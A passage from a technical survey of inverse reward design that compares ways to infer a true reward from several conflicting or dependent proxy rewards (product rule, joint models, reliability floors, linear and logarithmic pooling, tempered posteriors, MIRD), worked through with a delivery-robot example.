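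One of the methods they compare with theirs, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a separate rationality number for each demonstrator, multiplies likelihoods. They prove that it can fail by constructing datasets on which the error bound for their own set of rewards is as small as one likes, while every reward the likelihood method can select is wrong by at least a fixed amount. This happens partly because maximum likelihood tends to credit whatever demonstrators do often, including their frequent mistakes. The result covers specially built datasets in one environment and a method that picks a single best reward, but it bears on the product rule because the demonstration approximation to IRD uses the same kind of likelihood. The hard set has a weakness too, because somebody must declare the limits, and a limit that is too tight excludes the true reward.

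### Posteriors from a misspecified model

A conflict is one symptom of a misspecified model, and statisticians know in general terms what Bayesian inference does with such a model. The posterior odds between two candidates $w$ and $w'$ are

$$\frac{P(w\mid\text{proxies})}{P(w'\mid\text{proxies})}=\frac{P(w)}{P(w')}\,\exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^N\log\frac{P(\tilde w_i\mid w,\tilde M_i)}{P(\tilde w_i\mid w',\tilde M_i)}\Big).$$

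If the sites are independent draws from some population, the summed log-likelihood of each candidate reward grows like $N$ times its average per site. When one candidate has a lower average than another, its posterior probability relative to the other therefore shrinks exponentially with $N$, whether or not the model is true. Under mild conditions, the posterior concentrates on the candidates whose predictions have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the way the designer actually writes proxies. This divergence measures how badly one distribution predicts data from another. The posterior concentrates on the true reward if the model is right and the sites are varied enough. Otherwise, it may find only the best available fit to the proxies, which doesn't guarantee low regret at a new site.

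Suppose the delivery robot crosses some gravel that is fine and well rolled and some that is loose, and no feature separates them. After hundreds of sites, the product rule would assign high confidence to a single gravel weight that might suit neither surface. More data make this worse, because the extra sites remove the spread in the estimated weight that might have led a cautious planner to act conservatively.

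Misspecification can also rule out the true reward without producing a conflict. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies experts who share a reward but discount the future at different rates. If the learner assumes the wrong rates, the set of rewards that fits the experts may be non-empty but leave out the true one. With proxies, the same error could arise if the software misjudged how far ahead the robot was planning during the engineer's tuning.

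The width of the posterior is also unreliable. In well-behaved problems it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, with a constant that depends on the assumed likelihood and not on how much the data really vary. The assumed and actual variation agree when the model is right. But suppose the engineer copies each proxy she writes into an identical neighbouring site without looking at that site. The product rule counts each judgement twice, so the posterior becomes narrower by a factor of $\sqrt2$ although she has supplied no new information. A nominal 95% interval then contains the right value only about 83% of the time, even if everything else in the model is correct.

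## Theory of modelling the proxies together

An engineer who copies a proxy to a neighbouring site without examining that site breaks the independence assumption behind the product rule, because the copy depends on her earlier work as well as on what she wants. A *joint latent-reward model* drops this assumption. It keeps a single hidden true reward $w$ but assigns a joint probability to the whole set of proxies, $P(\tilde w_{1:N}\mid w,\tilde M_{1:N})$, which need not split into one factor per site. The modeller must then specify how the proxies depend on one another. Published models do this in different ways, and several keep more of the independence assumption than they appear to.

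### How proxies come to depend on one another

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes reward design as repeated revision. The designer writes a reward for a few environments, finds another where it fails, adds that environment to the set, and changes the reward until it works in all of them.

Reusing weights from an earlier environment does little harm if the engineer checks the behaviour they produce, because IRD uses only that behaviour. If she carries a weight of −2 from the business park to the college, watches the robot take the direct path and approves, she has made a new judgement about the college. Reuse is a problem when she doesn't watch, or when she accepts a mediocre route because the old weights already produce it.

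A repeated oversight is worse, because looking harder at each site doesn't remove it. Suppose she underestimates how much gravel wears out the wheels, so she judges every site as if the true weights were $w+\delta$. The likelihood is then

$$P(\tilde w_{1:N}\mid w,\tilde M_{1:N})=\int P(\delta)\prod_{i=1}^N P(\tilde w_i\mid w+\delta,\tilde M_i)\,d\delta .$$

The proxies are independent given both $w$ and $\delta$, but given $w$ alone they are dependent, because they share $\delta$. Visiting more sites can make the estimate of $w+\delta$ more precise, but it gives no information about how the sum divides between $w$ and $\delta$. If the prior on $w$ is flat and the gravel part of $\delta$ has a standard deviation of 1, the posterior for the true gravel weight has a standard deviation of at least 1, however many sites she visits.

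Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found a similar ceiling for numerical estimates with dependent errors. A set of such estimates is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones, often very few. In the simplest case, where all errors have the same variance and every pair has correlation $\rho$, $N$ estimates are as informative as $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With $\rho=0.2$, a hundred estimates are as informative as 4.8 independent ones, and no number of them is more informative than five. The formula doesn't transfer exactly to proxies, because a proxy isn't a numerical estimate of $w$.

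### One proxy for all the environments

The dependence is total when the designer writes a single proxy for every site. Ratner and colleagues needed a likelihood for this case because they wanted to compare joint design with independent design fairly, giving both the benefit of inference. They call the result "augmented" joint design. Write $\phi_i(w')$ for the feature totals that proxy $w'$ produces at site $i$. Their likelihood is the product rule with the same proxy in every factor:

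$$\prod_{i=1}^N\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,w^\top\phi_i(\tilde w)\big)}{\int\exp\big(\beta\,w^\top\phi_i(w')\big)\,dw'} .$$

He and Dragan instead add up the rewards over all the environments and take one exponential, which has one normaliser:

$$\frac{\exp\big(\beta\sum_i w^\top\phi_i(\tilde w)\big)}{\int\exp\big(\beta\sum_i w^\top\phi_i(w')\big)\,dw'} .$$

(Their printed formula attaches an environment index to the proxy inside the sum, but the text describes one reward for the whole set.)

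The two formulas have the same numerator, but their denominators reflect different assumptions about how the designer chooses a proxy. In He and Dragan's formula, she considers each possible proxy once and judges it by its total reward across the sites. In the product, she chooses separately at each site and happens to write the same proxy every time. Dividing the product by the probability of that coincidence, which depends on $w$, gives He and Dragan's formula. Ratner and colleagues write their version with a proportionality sign, which allows for that division, but they say they approximate it in the same way as independent design, which suggests a separate normaliser for each site.

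To see the difference in the delivery robot example, suppose the engineer writes a single gravel weight of −2 for the business park and the college together. As before, the possible proxies are 0, −0.5, −2 and −20, the true weight is 0, −5 or −15 with equal prior probability, and $\beta=0.1$.

| True gravel weight | Posterior, separate normalisers | Posterior, single exponential | Posterior, single exponential after an earlier −2 for the business park |
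|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| −5 | 89.3% | 94.0% | 99.2% |
| −15 | 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

(The last column concerns revision, discussed below.) With separate normalisers, the posterior is the same as when she wrote −2 for one site and −0.5 for the other, since those proxies produce the same routes. The single exponential favours −5 more strongly, because if −5 is the true weight, −2 is the only one of the four proxies that gets both sites right, and a sensible designer would almost certainly choose it. Separate normalisers don't capture this because they treat each site on its own, and two of the four proxies get the business park right while three get the college right.

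As $\beta$ grows, both formulas rule out the same candidates, provided that for each candidate some available proxy produces the best behaviour at every site. They then differ only in how they rank the remaining candidates.

Joint design also hides conflicts between environments. No single gravel weight produces the approved routes at both the business park and the third site, so an engineer who must write one proxy for both has to give up the approved routes at one of them. The robot receives only one list of weights, so it has no second proxy to compare it with. The only remaining evidence of the poor fit is the behaviour the proxy produces at the site she gave up on, which a posterior over $w$ can easily account for as a small mistake.

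### Revising one proxy and counting the early sites again

He and Dragan's method asks the designer for a new proxy each time it proposes an environment. In their joint mode, every proxy must work on all the environments so far. They update the belief by multiplying it by the likelihood of the latest proxy, on the stated assumption that this proxy is independent of the earlier ones. Writing out $T$ rounds that start with one environment and add one each time gives

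$$P_T(w)\;\propto\;P_0(w)\prod_{t=1}^T\frac{\exp\big(\beta\sum_{i\le t}w^\top\phi_i(\tilde w_t)\big)}{Z_{1:t}(w)},$$

where $Z_{1:t}(w)$ is the single normaliser for the first $t$ environments. The first environment appears in all $T$ factors and the last in only one. If each revision preserves the behaviour at earlier sites, the reward at site $i$ enters the exponent $T-i+1$ times. Four rounds produce ten site judgements from four sites, and four of the ten concern the first site.

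This double counting is inferred from the printed equation, and He and Dragan don't discuss it. Their update would be right if the designer reconsidered every old site from scratch in each round. Rechecking an old site has some value, because she might notice something she had missed. But He and Dragan describe a designer who revises her last proxy, so much of the apparent agreement between rounds comes from what she carried over.

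The last column of the table shows how much this can matter. The engineer first writes −2 for the business park alone, then finds that −2 also works for the college and leaves it unchanged. The repeated update counts her one judgement about the business park twice, so it gives a 0.8% probability that gravel is harmless, whereas the final proxy on its own gives 6.0%. He and Dragan approximate the belief with a finite set of sampled rewards and resample it after each round, so a candidate that loses all its samples early won't return later, even if the evidence against it was overstated.

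The simplest fix is to use only the latest proxy with the full set of environments, since the earlier proxies were drafts of it. A fuller fix would model each revision with a probability $P(\tilde w_t\mid\tilde w_{t-1},w,\tilde M_{1:t})$. Leaving the weights unchanged would then be evidence that the robot behaved well in the new environment, and changing them would be evidence that it behaved badly. This seems closer to what designers do, but it requires assumptions about how they revise the weights.

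He and Dragan's independent mode avoids the repetition by asking for a proxy that only has to work in the new environment. Research on pooling expert opinion has long dealt with the same general problem. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies a decision maker whose experts' opinions are dependent because the experts share information. Successive drafts by one engineer likewise draw on nearly all the same information.

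### Allowing for a careless proxy

Another approach lets each proxy be either sound or careless, with a hidden variable for which it is. Suppose the designer can write $K$ different proxies and, with probability $\epsilon$, picks one at random without regard to the true reward. Summing over the hidden variable gives

$$P(\tilde w_i\mid w,\tilde M_i)=(1-\epsilon)\,\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi_i\big)}{\tilde Z_i(w)}+\frac{\epsilon}{K}.$$

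The last term keeps the likelihood from falling below $\epsilon/K$, however badly a candidate reward explains a proxy, so one proxy can no longer all but eliminate a candidate. In the two-site example, the college proxy favours a true weight of −5 over −15 by a factor of about 7,300 without this term, and by a factor of 13 with it when $\epsilon=0.1$ and $K=4$.

The floor changes which rewards survive a conflict. When $\beta$ is large, the product rule settles on gravel weights that get both the business park and the third site wrong. With the floor, any such weight requires both proxies to be careless, which has a probability of about $\epsilon^2$. A weight that gets one of the sites right requires only one careless proxy. The posterior therefore splits into two groups and nearly abandons the compromise between them. (A planner that averages the weights can still land in the gap.)

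The floor has a drawback when every proxy is sound, as with the business park and the college. There it raises the posterior on −15 from 0.01% to 6.2% and lowers the posterior on −5 from 89.3% to 80.5%. A second college with the same layout would bring the posterior on −15 down to about 0.5%, so the drawback is mostly that more sites are needed. That could still be a serious burden if each site takes a day of tuning.

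If $\epsilon$ is fixed and each site has a separate coin toss, the proxies remain conditionally independent given $w$. The likelihood is still a product of one factor per site, but each factor penalizes a poor fit less. The proxies become dependent given $w$ when they share an unknown quantity, such as $\epsilon$ or a single $\beta$ for the designer. A poor fit at one site then reduces how much the model relies on her proxies at the others.

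Versions of this mixture have been published for other kinds of evidence. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026) uses the same mixture to infer from software agents' logs which actions must precede others. It adds uniform noise to a Boltzmann choice rule so that one out-of-order log entry can't drive the likelihood to zero.

Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, give every demonstrated action its own hidden reliability $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the action's value in the exponent. They want most reliabilities near 1 and a few near 0, so they write $\alpha=e^{-\gamma^2}$ and give $\gamma$ a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. Because of the long tails, a bad action's reliability can fall close to zero in the posterior, so the action has almost no effect on learning. A Gaussian prior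 makes such large values of $\gamma$ less likely, so the bad action keeps distorting the reward. Their method alternates between estimating the reward and estimating the reliabilities, and it beat earlier methods on synthetic data and on real vehicle routes. Treating a proxy as $\beta$ demonstrations suggests that the method can be applied directly to reward design, with one reliability per proxy instead of one per action.

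O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review proofs that suitable heavy-tailed models reject some information sources entirely as the conflict between sources grows. The proofs cover fairly simple parameters, such as the centre and spread of a distribution, and O'Hagan and Pericchi warn that these results don't begin to address models of the complexity used in practice. The proofs are far from covering an IRD likelihood, whose normaliser contains a planning problem.

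### Telling carelessness from a missing feature

A poor fit can also mean that the robot lacks the feature the designer cares about. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) infer the objective and $\beta$ together. In their main example, a person pushes a robot arm to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot has no feature for distance to the table. None of its candidate objectives explains the push, so the estimate of $\beta$ falls. Bobu and colleagues interpret this as low confidence in the robot's own list of objectives. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the robot updates its reward as usual if the estimate of $\beta$ is above a threshold, and starts learning a new feature if it is below.

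The proxy for the delivery robot's third site could be interpreted in two ways. If the engineer was in a hurry, the robot should discount it. If the gravel there really was fine and well rolled, discounting the proxy would discard the only evidence that surfaces differ. The likelihood can be equally low in both cases. Similarly, Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a flexible set of objectives may fit a person's input fairly well even when she wants something outside that set, so the robot mistakes the missing feature for slight noise. More varied input would eventually reveal the mistake.

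When two proxies conflict, it is also unclear which one is careless. Research on crowds of annotators has studied this problem. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) learn one reward, along with a trust value for each expert that can be positive, near zero or negative. They prove that, even when the experts' comparisons overlap enough, the data can't distinguish a reward and its trust values from the same values with every sign reversed. Their method therefore depends on reliable experts outnumbering adversarial ones. In synthetic tests with such a majority, it recovered the right sign about 99% of the time. Designers are rarely adversarial, so sign reversal is a smaller worry for proxies. But when two proxies disagree, neither is in the majority, so the robot must rely on its prior and on how badly each proxy fits.

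Hosseini and colleagues also contrast two models of unreliable experts. In one, an expert reports the wrong preference with a fixed probability, however large the difference between the options. This resembles the careless-proxy floor, and only the floor describes well a designer who uploads the wrong file, because that error can be any size. In the other model, a trust value scales the difference, so an expert with positive trust makes large mistakes less often than small ones. This scaling resembles a low $\beta$, which is a better fit for a designer who is slightly impatient everywhere.

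Learning $\beta$ makes the scale of the rewards ambiguous again. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates worker reliability and item rewards together from comparisons. In its model, multiplying all the rewards by a constant and dividing every reliability by it leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the paper fixes the scale of the rewards. Similarly, in IRD, a reliable designer whose true reward has small weights is indistinguishable from an unreliable one whose true reward has large weights. For the delivery robot, fixing the weight on distance at −1 removes this ambiguity.

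*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It assumes each comparison of two responses has a hidden true preference, and alternates between estimating those preferences and estimating the annotators' reliability.

One can also measure reliability in advance. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) fits $\beta$ by asking a person for feedback on four known reward functions, five times each, then uses that value to infer an unknown reward function. A company could ask its engineer to write proxies for rewards it already knows, but she might take more care in a test than on a busy day.

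All these models add assumptions about how people err, and those assumptions may be wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that, for a finite set of demonstrations, even a small error in the assumed human model can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. The paper also gives conditions under which refining the human model steadily improves the inferred reward. Adding a reliability variable is therefore a reasonable refinement, but it isn't guaranteed to improve the inferred reward in general.

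### Scaling up a shared reward

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026), the most recent system in this family, learns one reward from four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, where a supervisor interrupts the agent. Because sampling the posterior is slow, it trains a neural network to output an approximate posterior directly, as a mean and a variance of the reward for each state and action.

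All the feedback types share that network and a second one that estimates the long-run value of actions. Each type has its own likelihood. For ratings, the method learns the cut-points between adjacent scores. Comparisons and demonstrations have their own values of $\beta$, and stops have parameters for how quickly the supervisor loses patience. A user can set these noise parameters or infer them. The training objective adds up the log-likelihoods, so the user doesn't have to choose a weight for each type.

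MAVRL adds the log-likelihoods from its sources, which is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, and Baur and colleagues state that the observations are conditionally independent given the reward. MAVRL is therefore a scalable form of the product rule. It learns from all the sources together but doesn't model dependence between their errors.

Baur and colleagues tested MAVRL in three grid worlds and three standard control tasks, scoring a random policy at 0 and a policy trained on the true reward at 100. With all four feedback types, scores ranged from 93.5 to 100. In the lunar-lander task, demonstrations alone did better, at 115.7. Averaging separately trained rewards scored 54.9 on one grid where joint inference scored 100, partly because the separate rewards had different scales. On the grids, MAVRL took about 5 seconds, against about 155 for a sampling method with comparable or worse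 results. Some of the gain from combining types comes from having more feedback in total. With the total number of samples fixed, a single informative type often beat a mixture on the grids, while mixtures matched or beat the best single type on the control tasks.

The tests with corrupted feedback are the most relevant to conflicting proxies. On two grids, the combined model kept at least 90% of its normal score when the comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted, whereas models trained on only one of those types kept between 22% and 79%. Corrupting the demonstrations reduced the combined model's score to between 38% and 50% of normal, even though the grid experiments used only one demonstration, alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. If a model overestimates one source's reliability, that source could outweigh hundreds of other observations, a danger that a reliability floor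 addresses.

These experiments used simulated feedback about a known reward. The feedback included no proxy rewards, and no experiment simulated a misunderstanding of the task shared by all the sources. Adding proxies would require an IRD likelihood, whose normaliser takes a lot of computation.

The lay summary of *MAVRL* also says that the model's uncertainty shows where feedback was scarce or contradictory. This is plausible for scarce feedback, but less certain for contradictory feedback when the likelihoods are multiplied together. In the comparison model, two opposite verdicts on the same pair pull the reward difference towards zero and constrain it there at least as tightly as two matching verdicts would constrain it elsewhere.

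### What happens to the weight on ice

The delivery robot still can't learn the true ice weight from any of these models, because the weight drops out of both the single exponential and the product. Counting a site twice doesn't help, since squaring a flat likelihood leaves it flat. The reliability model only adds a constant, and a learned $\beta$ multiplies a reward that has no ice term. Including a shared oversight $\delta$ doesn't help either, because no behaviour depended on the engineer's opinion of ice.

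MAVRL is a partial exception because its network assigns rewards to states directly, without a list of weights. It outputs a mean and a variance even for an icy state absent from the feedback, but those numbers come from the network's extrapolation, because the training objective pulls its output towards the prior only at states that occur in the feedback.

If the prior links gravel to ice, evidence about gravel also changes the robot's beliefs about ice, and so do errors in the joint model. For example, a robot that counts the evidence from the business park twice will be too confident about gravel and therefore about ice.

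When a feature is added later, He and Dragan recompute the posterior from all the earlier proxies, with an extra weight for the new feature. The old sites still provide no evidence about ice, but they do provide evidence about the looseness of gravel, which was present all along but which nobody measured. If the business park's gravel was loose and the third site's was well rolled, the two proxies no longer conflict.

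An error model could also connect a written weight to the true one. Suppose the designer writes each weight as its true value plus an error whose typical size is the same for every feature. Consistent gravel weights across many sites would then suggest that her errors are small, so the robot would take her −1,000 for ice seriously. None of the models above does this, since they all use only behaviour or judgements of it. Such a model would use the foresight that IRD discards, but the robot would trust an accidental zero just as much.

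## Theory of keeping a wide distribution when the proxies disagree

When the proxies for the business park and the third site conflict, the product rule settles on gravel weights that suit neither site. An error model can prevent this, but someone must first describe what mistakes the designer makes, and that description may be wrong. A *conservative combination* doesn't need the description. It keeps a wide distribution over rewards when the proxies disagree, so it doesn't rule out either proxy's weights.

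### Averaging the posteriors

The simplest conservative rule computes a posterior for each site on its own and averages them. Statisticians who study how to merge experts' probabilities call this *linear pooling*. *Logarithmic pooling* raises the posteriors to powers and multiplies them. If $p_i(w)$ is the posterior from site $i$ alone, and the numbers $\lambda_i$ add up to one, the two rules are

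$$p_{\text{lin}}(w)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,p_i(w),\qquad p_{\log}(w)\;\propto\;\prod_i p_i(w)^{\lambda_i}.$$

The product rule is a relative of the logarithmic pool, but its powers are all one, so they add up to the number of sites. The survey *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) gives a formula that covers both. With the prior as the reference distribution, it becomes

$$p(w)\;\propto\;P(w)^{1-\sum_i\lambda_i}\prod_i p_i(w)^{\lambda_i}\;\propto\;P(w)\prod_i P(\tilde w_i\mid w,\tilde M_i)^{\lambda_i}.$$

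The second form follows because each $p_i$ is the prior times a likelihood. Setting every $\lambda_i$ to one gives the product rule.

Suppose the delivery robot's true gravel weight is 0, −0.5 or −3 with equal prior probability, and the engineer can write 0, −0.1, −2 or −20. We use $\beta=0.5$ instead of the 0.1 in the earlier examples, which makes the conflict sharper. The engineer writes −2 at the business park and −0.1 at the third site.

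| True gravel weight | Business park alone | Third site alone | Product rule | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 0.01% | 92.4% | 7.6% | 22.3% | 46.2% |
| −0.5 | 0.7% | 7.6% | 92.4% | 77.7% | 4.1% |
| −3 | 99.3% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 49.7% |

The product rule assigns 92% probability to −0.5, a value that is wrong for both sites and has at most 8% probability based on either site alone. The linear pool has a peak for each site and assigns almost no probability to the values between them.

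*Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares averaging to a logical "or" and multiplying to a logical "and". It proves that the linear pool, the logarithmic pool and a family of rules between them all give at least the geometric mean of the separate densities at every point. The guarantee doesn't extend to the product rule. If the true weight is −3, the geometric mean of its two posterior probabilities is about one in a million. The logarithmic pool gives −3 a probability of about 37 in a million, and the product rule gives it two in a billion.

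### When averaging is the right rule

*Fusion of Probability Density Functions* explains that linear pooling can be interpreted as model averaging, where exactly one of several models is right and $\lambda_i$ is the probability that it is model $i$. For proxies, this means that one site's proxy is sound, the others carry no information, and the robot can't tell which is which. The product rule assumes that all the proxies are sound. Cella (2026), in *Valid and efficient possibilistic fusion*, reports the same division in possibility theory, a relative of probability theory that ranks values by how plausible they are. Statisticians there use "and" rules when every source is reliable and "or" rules when at least one unknown source may not be.

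*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) bases the choice of pooling rule on what evidence the experts have. If they have separate evidence and a shared prior, the right rule is the product rule, which multiplies their probabilities and divides out the extra copies of the prior. Experts who each reach 90% from a much lower prior, on separate evidence, should be more than 90% sure as a group. If they all have the same evidence, Dietrich and List prefer the logarithmic pool, which leaves a unanimous opinion unchanged. An engineer who copies a proxy to an identical neighbouring site without looking adds no evidence, so it is correct that pooling the copy with the original logarithmically leaves the distribution unchanged.

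Dietrich and List justify linear pooling as a fair way to represent everyone's opinion, and find no justification for it as a way to track the truth. But they assume the experts' information is sound, and a conflict between proxies is a reason to doubt that.

Averaging dilutes the evidence when the proxies are sound. In the earlier example with the business park and the college, which are compatible, the product rule gave 89% to the only gravel weight that fits both sites, while the linear pool gives it 49%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. If two experts each nearly rule out a different bed, the monster is very probably under the third, yet the linear pool gives that bed only 49.98%. The dilution gets worse with more sites. If one site in ten has ice, an equally weighted average takes nine tenths of its belief about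 ice from the prior, however clear the evidence from the tenth site is.

Later evidence can narrow an averaged distribution. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, discuss a theorem of Raiffa's on updating a linear pool, or weighted average of distributions, by Bayes' rule. The update multiplies each source's weight by the probability that source gave the new evidence, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If the robot asks the engineer a question, and her answer had a probability of 0.9 under the business park's posterior and 0.1 under the third site's, equal weights become 0.9 and 0.1.

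A still more cautious robot keeps the separate posteriors as a set instead of averaging them, and plans for the worst case across the set. Elkin and Pettigrew favour such sets for several purposes, but note that one extreme opinion can widen the set until it is almost uninformative, and that there is no settled way to give a bad source less weight. A single carelessly written proxy would widen the robot's set in the same way.

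A planner that uses only the mean weight loses much of the benefit of averaging. The linear pool in the table has a mean of about −1.5 but assigns zero probability to that value.

### Raising likelihoods to a power below one

A middle course keeps the product but raises every likelihood to a power $\eta$ between zero and one:

$$p_\eta(w)\;\propto\;P(w)\prod_i P(\tilde w_i\mid w,\tilde M_i)^{\eta}.$$

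*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews this and related repairs for models known to be wrong. A power below one widens the posterior. With $N$ sites, $\eta=1/N$ gives the equal-weight logarithmic pool. For the engineer who copies each proxy once, $\eta=1/2$ exactly undoes the double counting.

In IRD, lowering the designer rationality $\beta$ has a similar effect to tempering the likelihood. Under the demonstration approximation, the likelihood is a ratio raised to the power $\beta$, so tempering it with exponent $\eta$ is the same as lowering $\beta$ to $\eta\beta$. The two are not equivalent in the exact model, because tempering also raises the normaliser to the power $\eta$ but leaves the $\beta$ inside it unchanged.

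With a flat prior, tempering widens the posterior without moving its peak, because raising the likelihood to any positive power leaves the candidates in the same order. This makes it a poor remedy for conflicting proxies. In the table above, even $\eta=0.1$ leaves −0.5 as the most probable weight, at 52%, with 41% on 0 and 7% on −3.

Someone must also choose the power. Jewson lists methods that match the posterior's spread to the spread found by resampling the data, or that aim for intervals that contain the right value as often as they should. With only three delivery sites, there is very little data to resample. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) examines a simpler proposal, comparing the real data with data simulated from the tempered model, and proves that this check can't distinguish one power from another in the standard Gaussian linear model.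 *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) notes that powers below one can add robustness in small to moderate samples, which is encouraging for reward design because designers rarely tune at hundreds of sites. But a single power can't in general correct the spread for every parameter at once, which is a problem for a robot whose proxies conflict about gravel and agree about grass, because it needs more caution only about gravel.

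### What MIRD asks of a distribution

Krasheninnikov and colleagues built *Multitask Inverse Reward Design* (MIRD) for two reward functions, from any source, that conflict because the model behind at least one of them contains an error. In their opening example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. They want the robot to postpone judgement about which reward is right. Until then, it has to use the distribution to act, ask useful questions, and avoid destroying options it may later need. They derive four desiderata for the distribution from these uses.

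The distribution should give some probability to every reward that takes each feature's weight from one proxy or the other, because errors may affect features separately. The first proxy may have the right weight for gravel and the second the right weight for grass. If the proxies differ on $m$ features, there are $2^m$ such rewards.

The distribution should also cover trade-offs between those the proxies imply. Suppose an assistant can book Alice a flight that costs \$1 and takes 9 hours, or one for \$2 and 5 hours, \$6 and 2 hours, or \$9 and 1 hour. One proxy has weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, so an hour is worth \$9 and the fastest flight is best. The other has weights of −9 per dollar and −1 per hour, so an hour is worth about 11 cents and the cheapest flight is best. The \$2 flight is best if an hour is worth between \$0.25 and \$1.33, and the \$6 flight is best if it is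 worth between \$1.33 and \$3. Alice may well want one of these two flights, so the assistant should consider rewards that favor them and ask her.

The distribution should be informative, meaning that where the two proxies lead to the same behaviour, its rewards should too. In the strong version, if both proxies produce the same expected amount of a feature, every reward in the distribution must also produce that amount. The medium version requires this only when the proxies agree on all the features, and the weak version only when all the mixed rewards agree as well.

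Finally, the distribution should be balanced, so that a reward drawn from it leads to the first proxy's behaviour about as often as the second's. Otherwise, a proxy written with large numbers could outweigh the other.

### The algorithm and its two theorems

MIRD mixes the behaviors that the proxies produce in an agent, then infers rewards that explain the mixture. Drawing each sample from its posterior takes four steps.

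1. Draw a mixing share $b$ between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution.
2. Simulate a set of paths in the environment, using the first proxy with probability $b$ for each path and the second otherwise. The simulated agent plans noisily: it picks an action with probability proportional to $\exp(kQ)$, where $Q$ is the action's long-run value and $k$ its rationality.
3. Fit one reward to the whole set by maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. This finds the reward under which the same noisy planner would most probably have produced those paths.
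4. Store that reward, and start again with a new $b$.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues set both parameters of the Beta distribution to 0.5, which makes lopsided shares more likely than even ones. About 41% of draws give more than 90% of the paths to one proxy.

Write $F_1$ and $F_2$ for the feature expectations of the noisy planner under the two proxies, and $F_w$ for those under a reward $w$ in the posterior. Theorem 1 states that

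$$F_w=\alpha F_1+(1-\alpha)F_2\quad\text{for some }\alpha\text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

The simulated set has this property by construction, since a share of its paths comes from each proxy. Maximum causal entropy fitting passes it on, because the fitted reward makes the planner reproduce the average features of its demonstrations. (The proof treats the simulated averages as exact. A finite set of noisy paths matches them only approximately.)

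The theorem implies two of the desiderata. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ agree on a feature, every mixture of them agrees with them on it, so MIRD is informative in the strong sense. And when the Beta distribution is symmetric, neither proxy's behaviour has an advantage.

Theorem 2 concerns the true reward $w^*$, and says that

$$\min_{w\,\in\,\text{posterior}} w^{*\top}F_w=\min\big(w^{*\top}F_1,\;w^{*\top}F_2\big).$$

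By Theorem 1, the behaviours produced by rewards in the posterior lie on a line segment between $F_1$ and $F_2$. The true reward is linear in the features, so its lowest value on the segment is at one of the ends. Therefore, no reward in the posterior does worse than the worse of the two proxies, even if the true reward isn't in the posterior. But the theorem covers only the environment used for the simulation, and if both proxies do terribly there, rewards in the posterior may too.

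Both theorems concern an agent that follows a single reward from the posterior. An agent that maximises expected reward follows the average of them, and the average can fall outside the guarantee. This is awkward, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues assume an agent of roughly that kind, one that maximises expected reward while it learns more. In practice they pair the distribution with a planner that looks at each sampled reward separately. It subtracts from an action's value a penalty proportional to

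$$\mathbb E_w\big[\max\big(Q_w(s,\varnothing)-Q_w(s,a),\,0\big)\big],$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The penalty is large when an action would ruin the prospects of some rewards in the distribution. The planner applies it only when choosing the next action, so the robot can begin a drastic plan and stop just before the irreversible step.

### A state that neither proxy would choose

Krasheninnikov and colleagues use a four-state example to show why they mix behaviours instead of weights. The agent starts in state 1 and must move permanently to state 2, 3 or 4. The proxies are $[1,0,0]$ and $[0,1,0]$. The following feature values produce the result they describe.

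| State | Features | Reward under $[1,0,0]$ | Reward under $[0,1,0]$ | Reward under the sum $[1,1,0]$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | (0.8, 0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The first proxy leads to state 2 and the second to state 3, and both states have 1 unit of the third feature. Adding the proxies leads to state 4, which has none. If the third feature is an undamaged doorstep, both designers saw the robot leave the doorstep alone and saw no need to mention it, but a robot that follows the sum of the proxies damages it.

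With an even mix, half of the paths MIRD simulates end in state 2 and half in state 3, so the paths almost always have the third feature. A positive multiple of $[0,0,1]$ explains them. MIRD therefore infers that the third feature is valuable, although neither designer wrote this down, because the behaviour under both proxies almost always produces it.

State 4 scores 0.8 under both proxies, and the designer might prefer that compromise and not care about the doorstep, but MIRD can't propose that state.

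### Mixing the weights feature by feature

A variant called MIRD-IF, for "independent features", changes the second step to draw each path's reward from all the mixed rewards. The shares come from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two options. The posterior then covers behaviours that arise when each proxy is right about different features.

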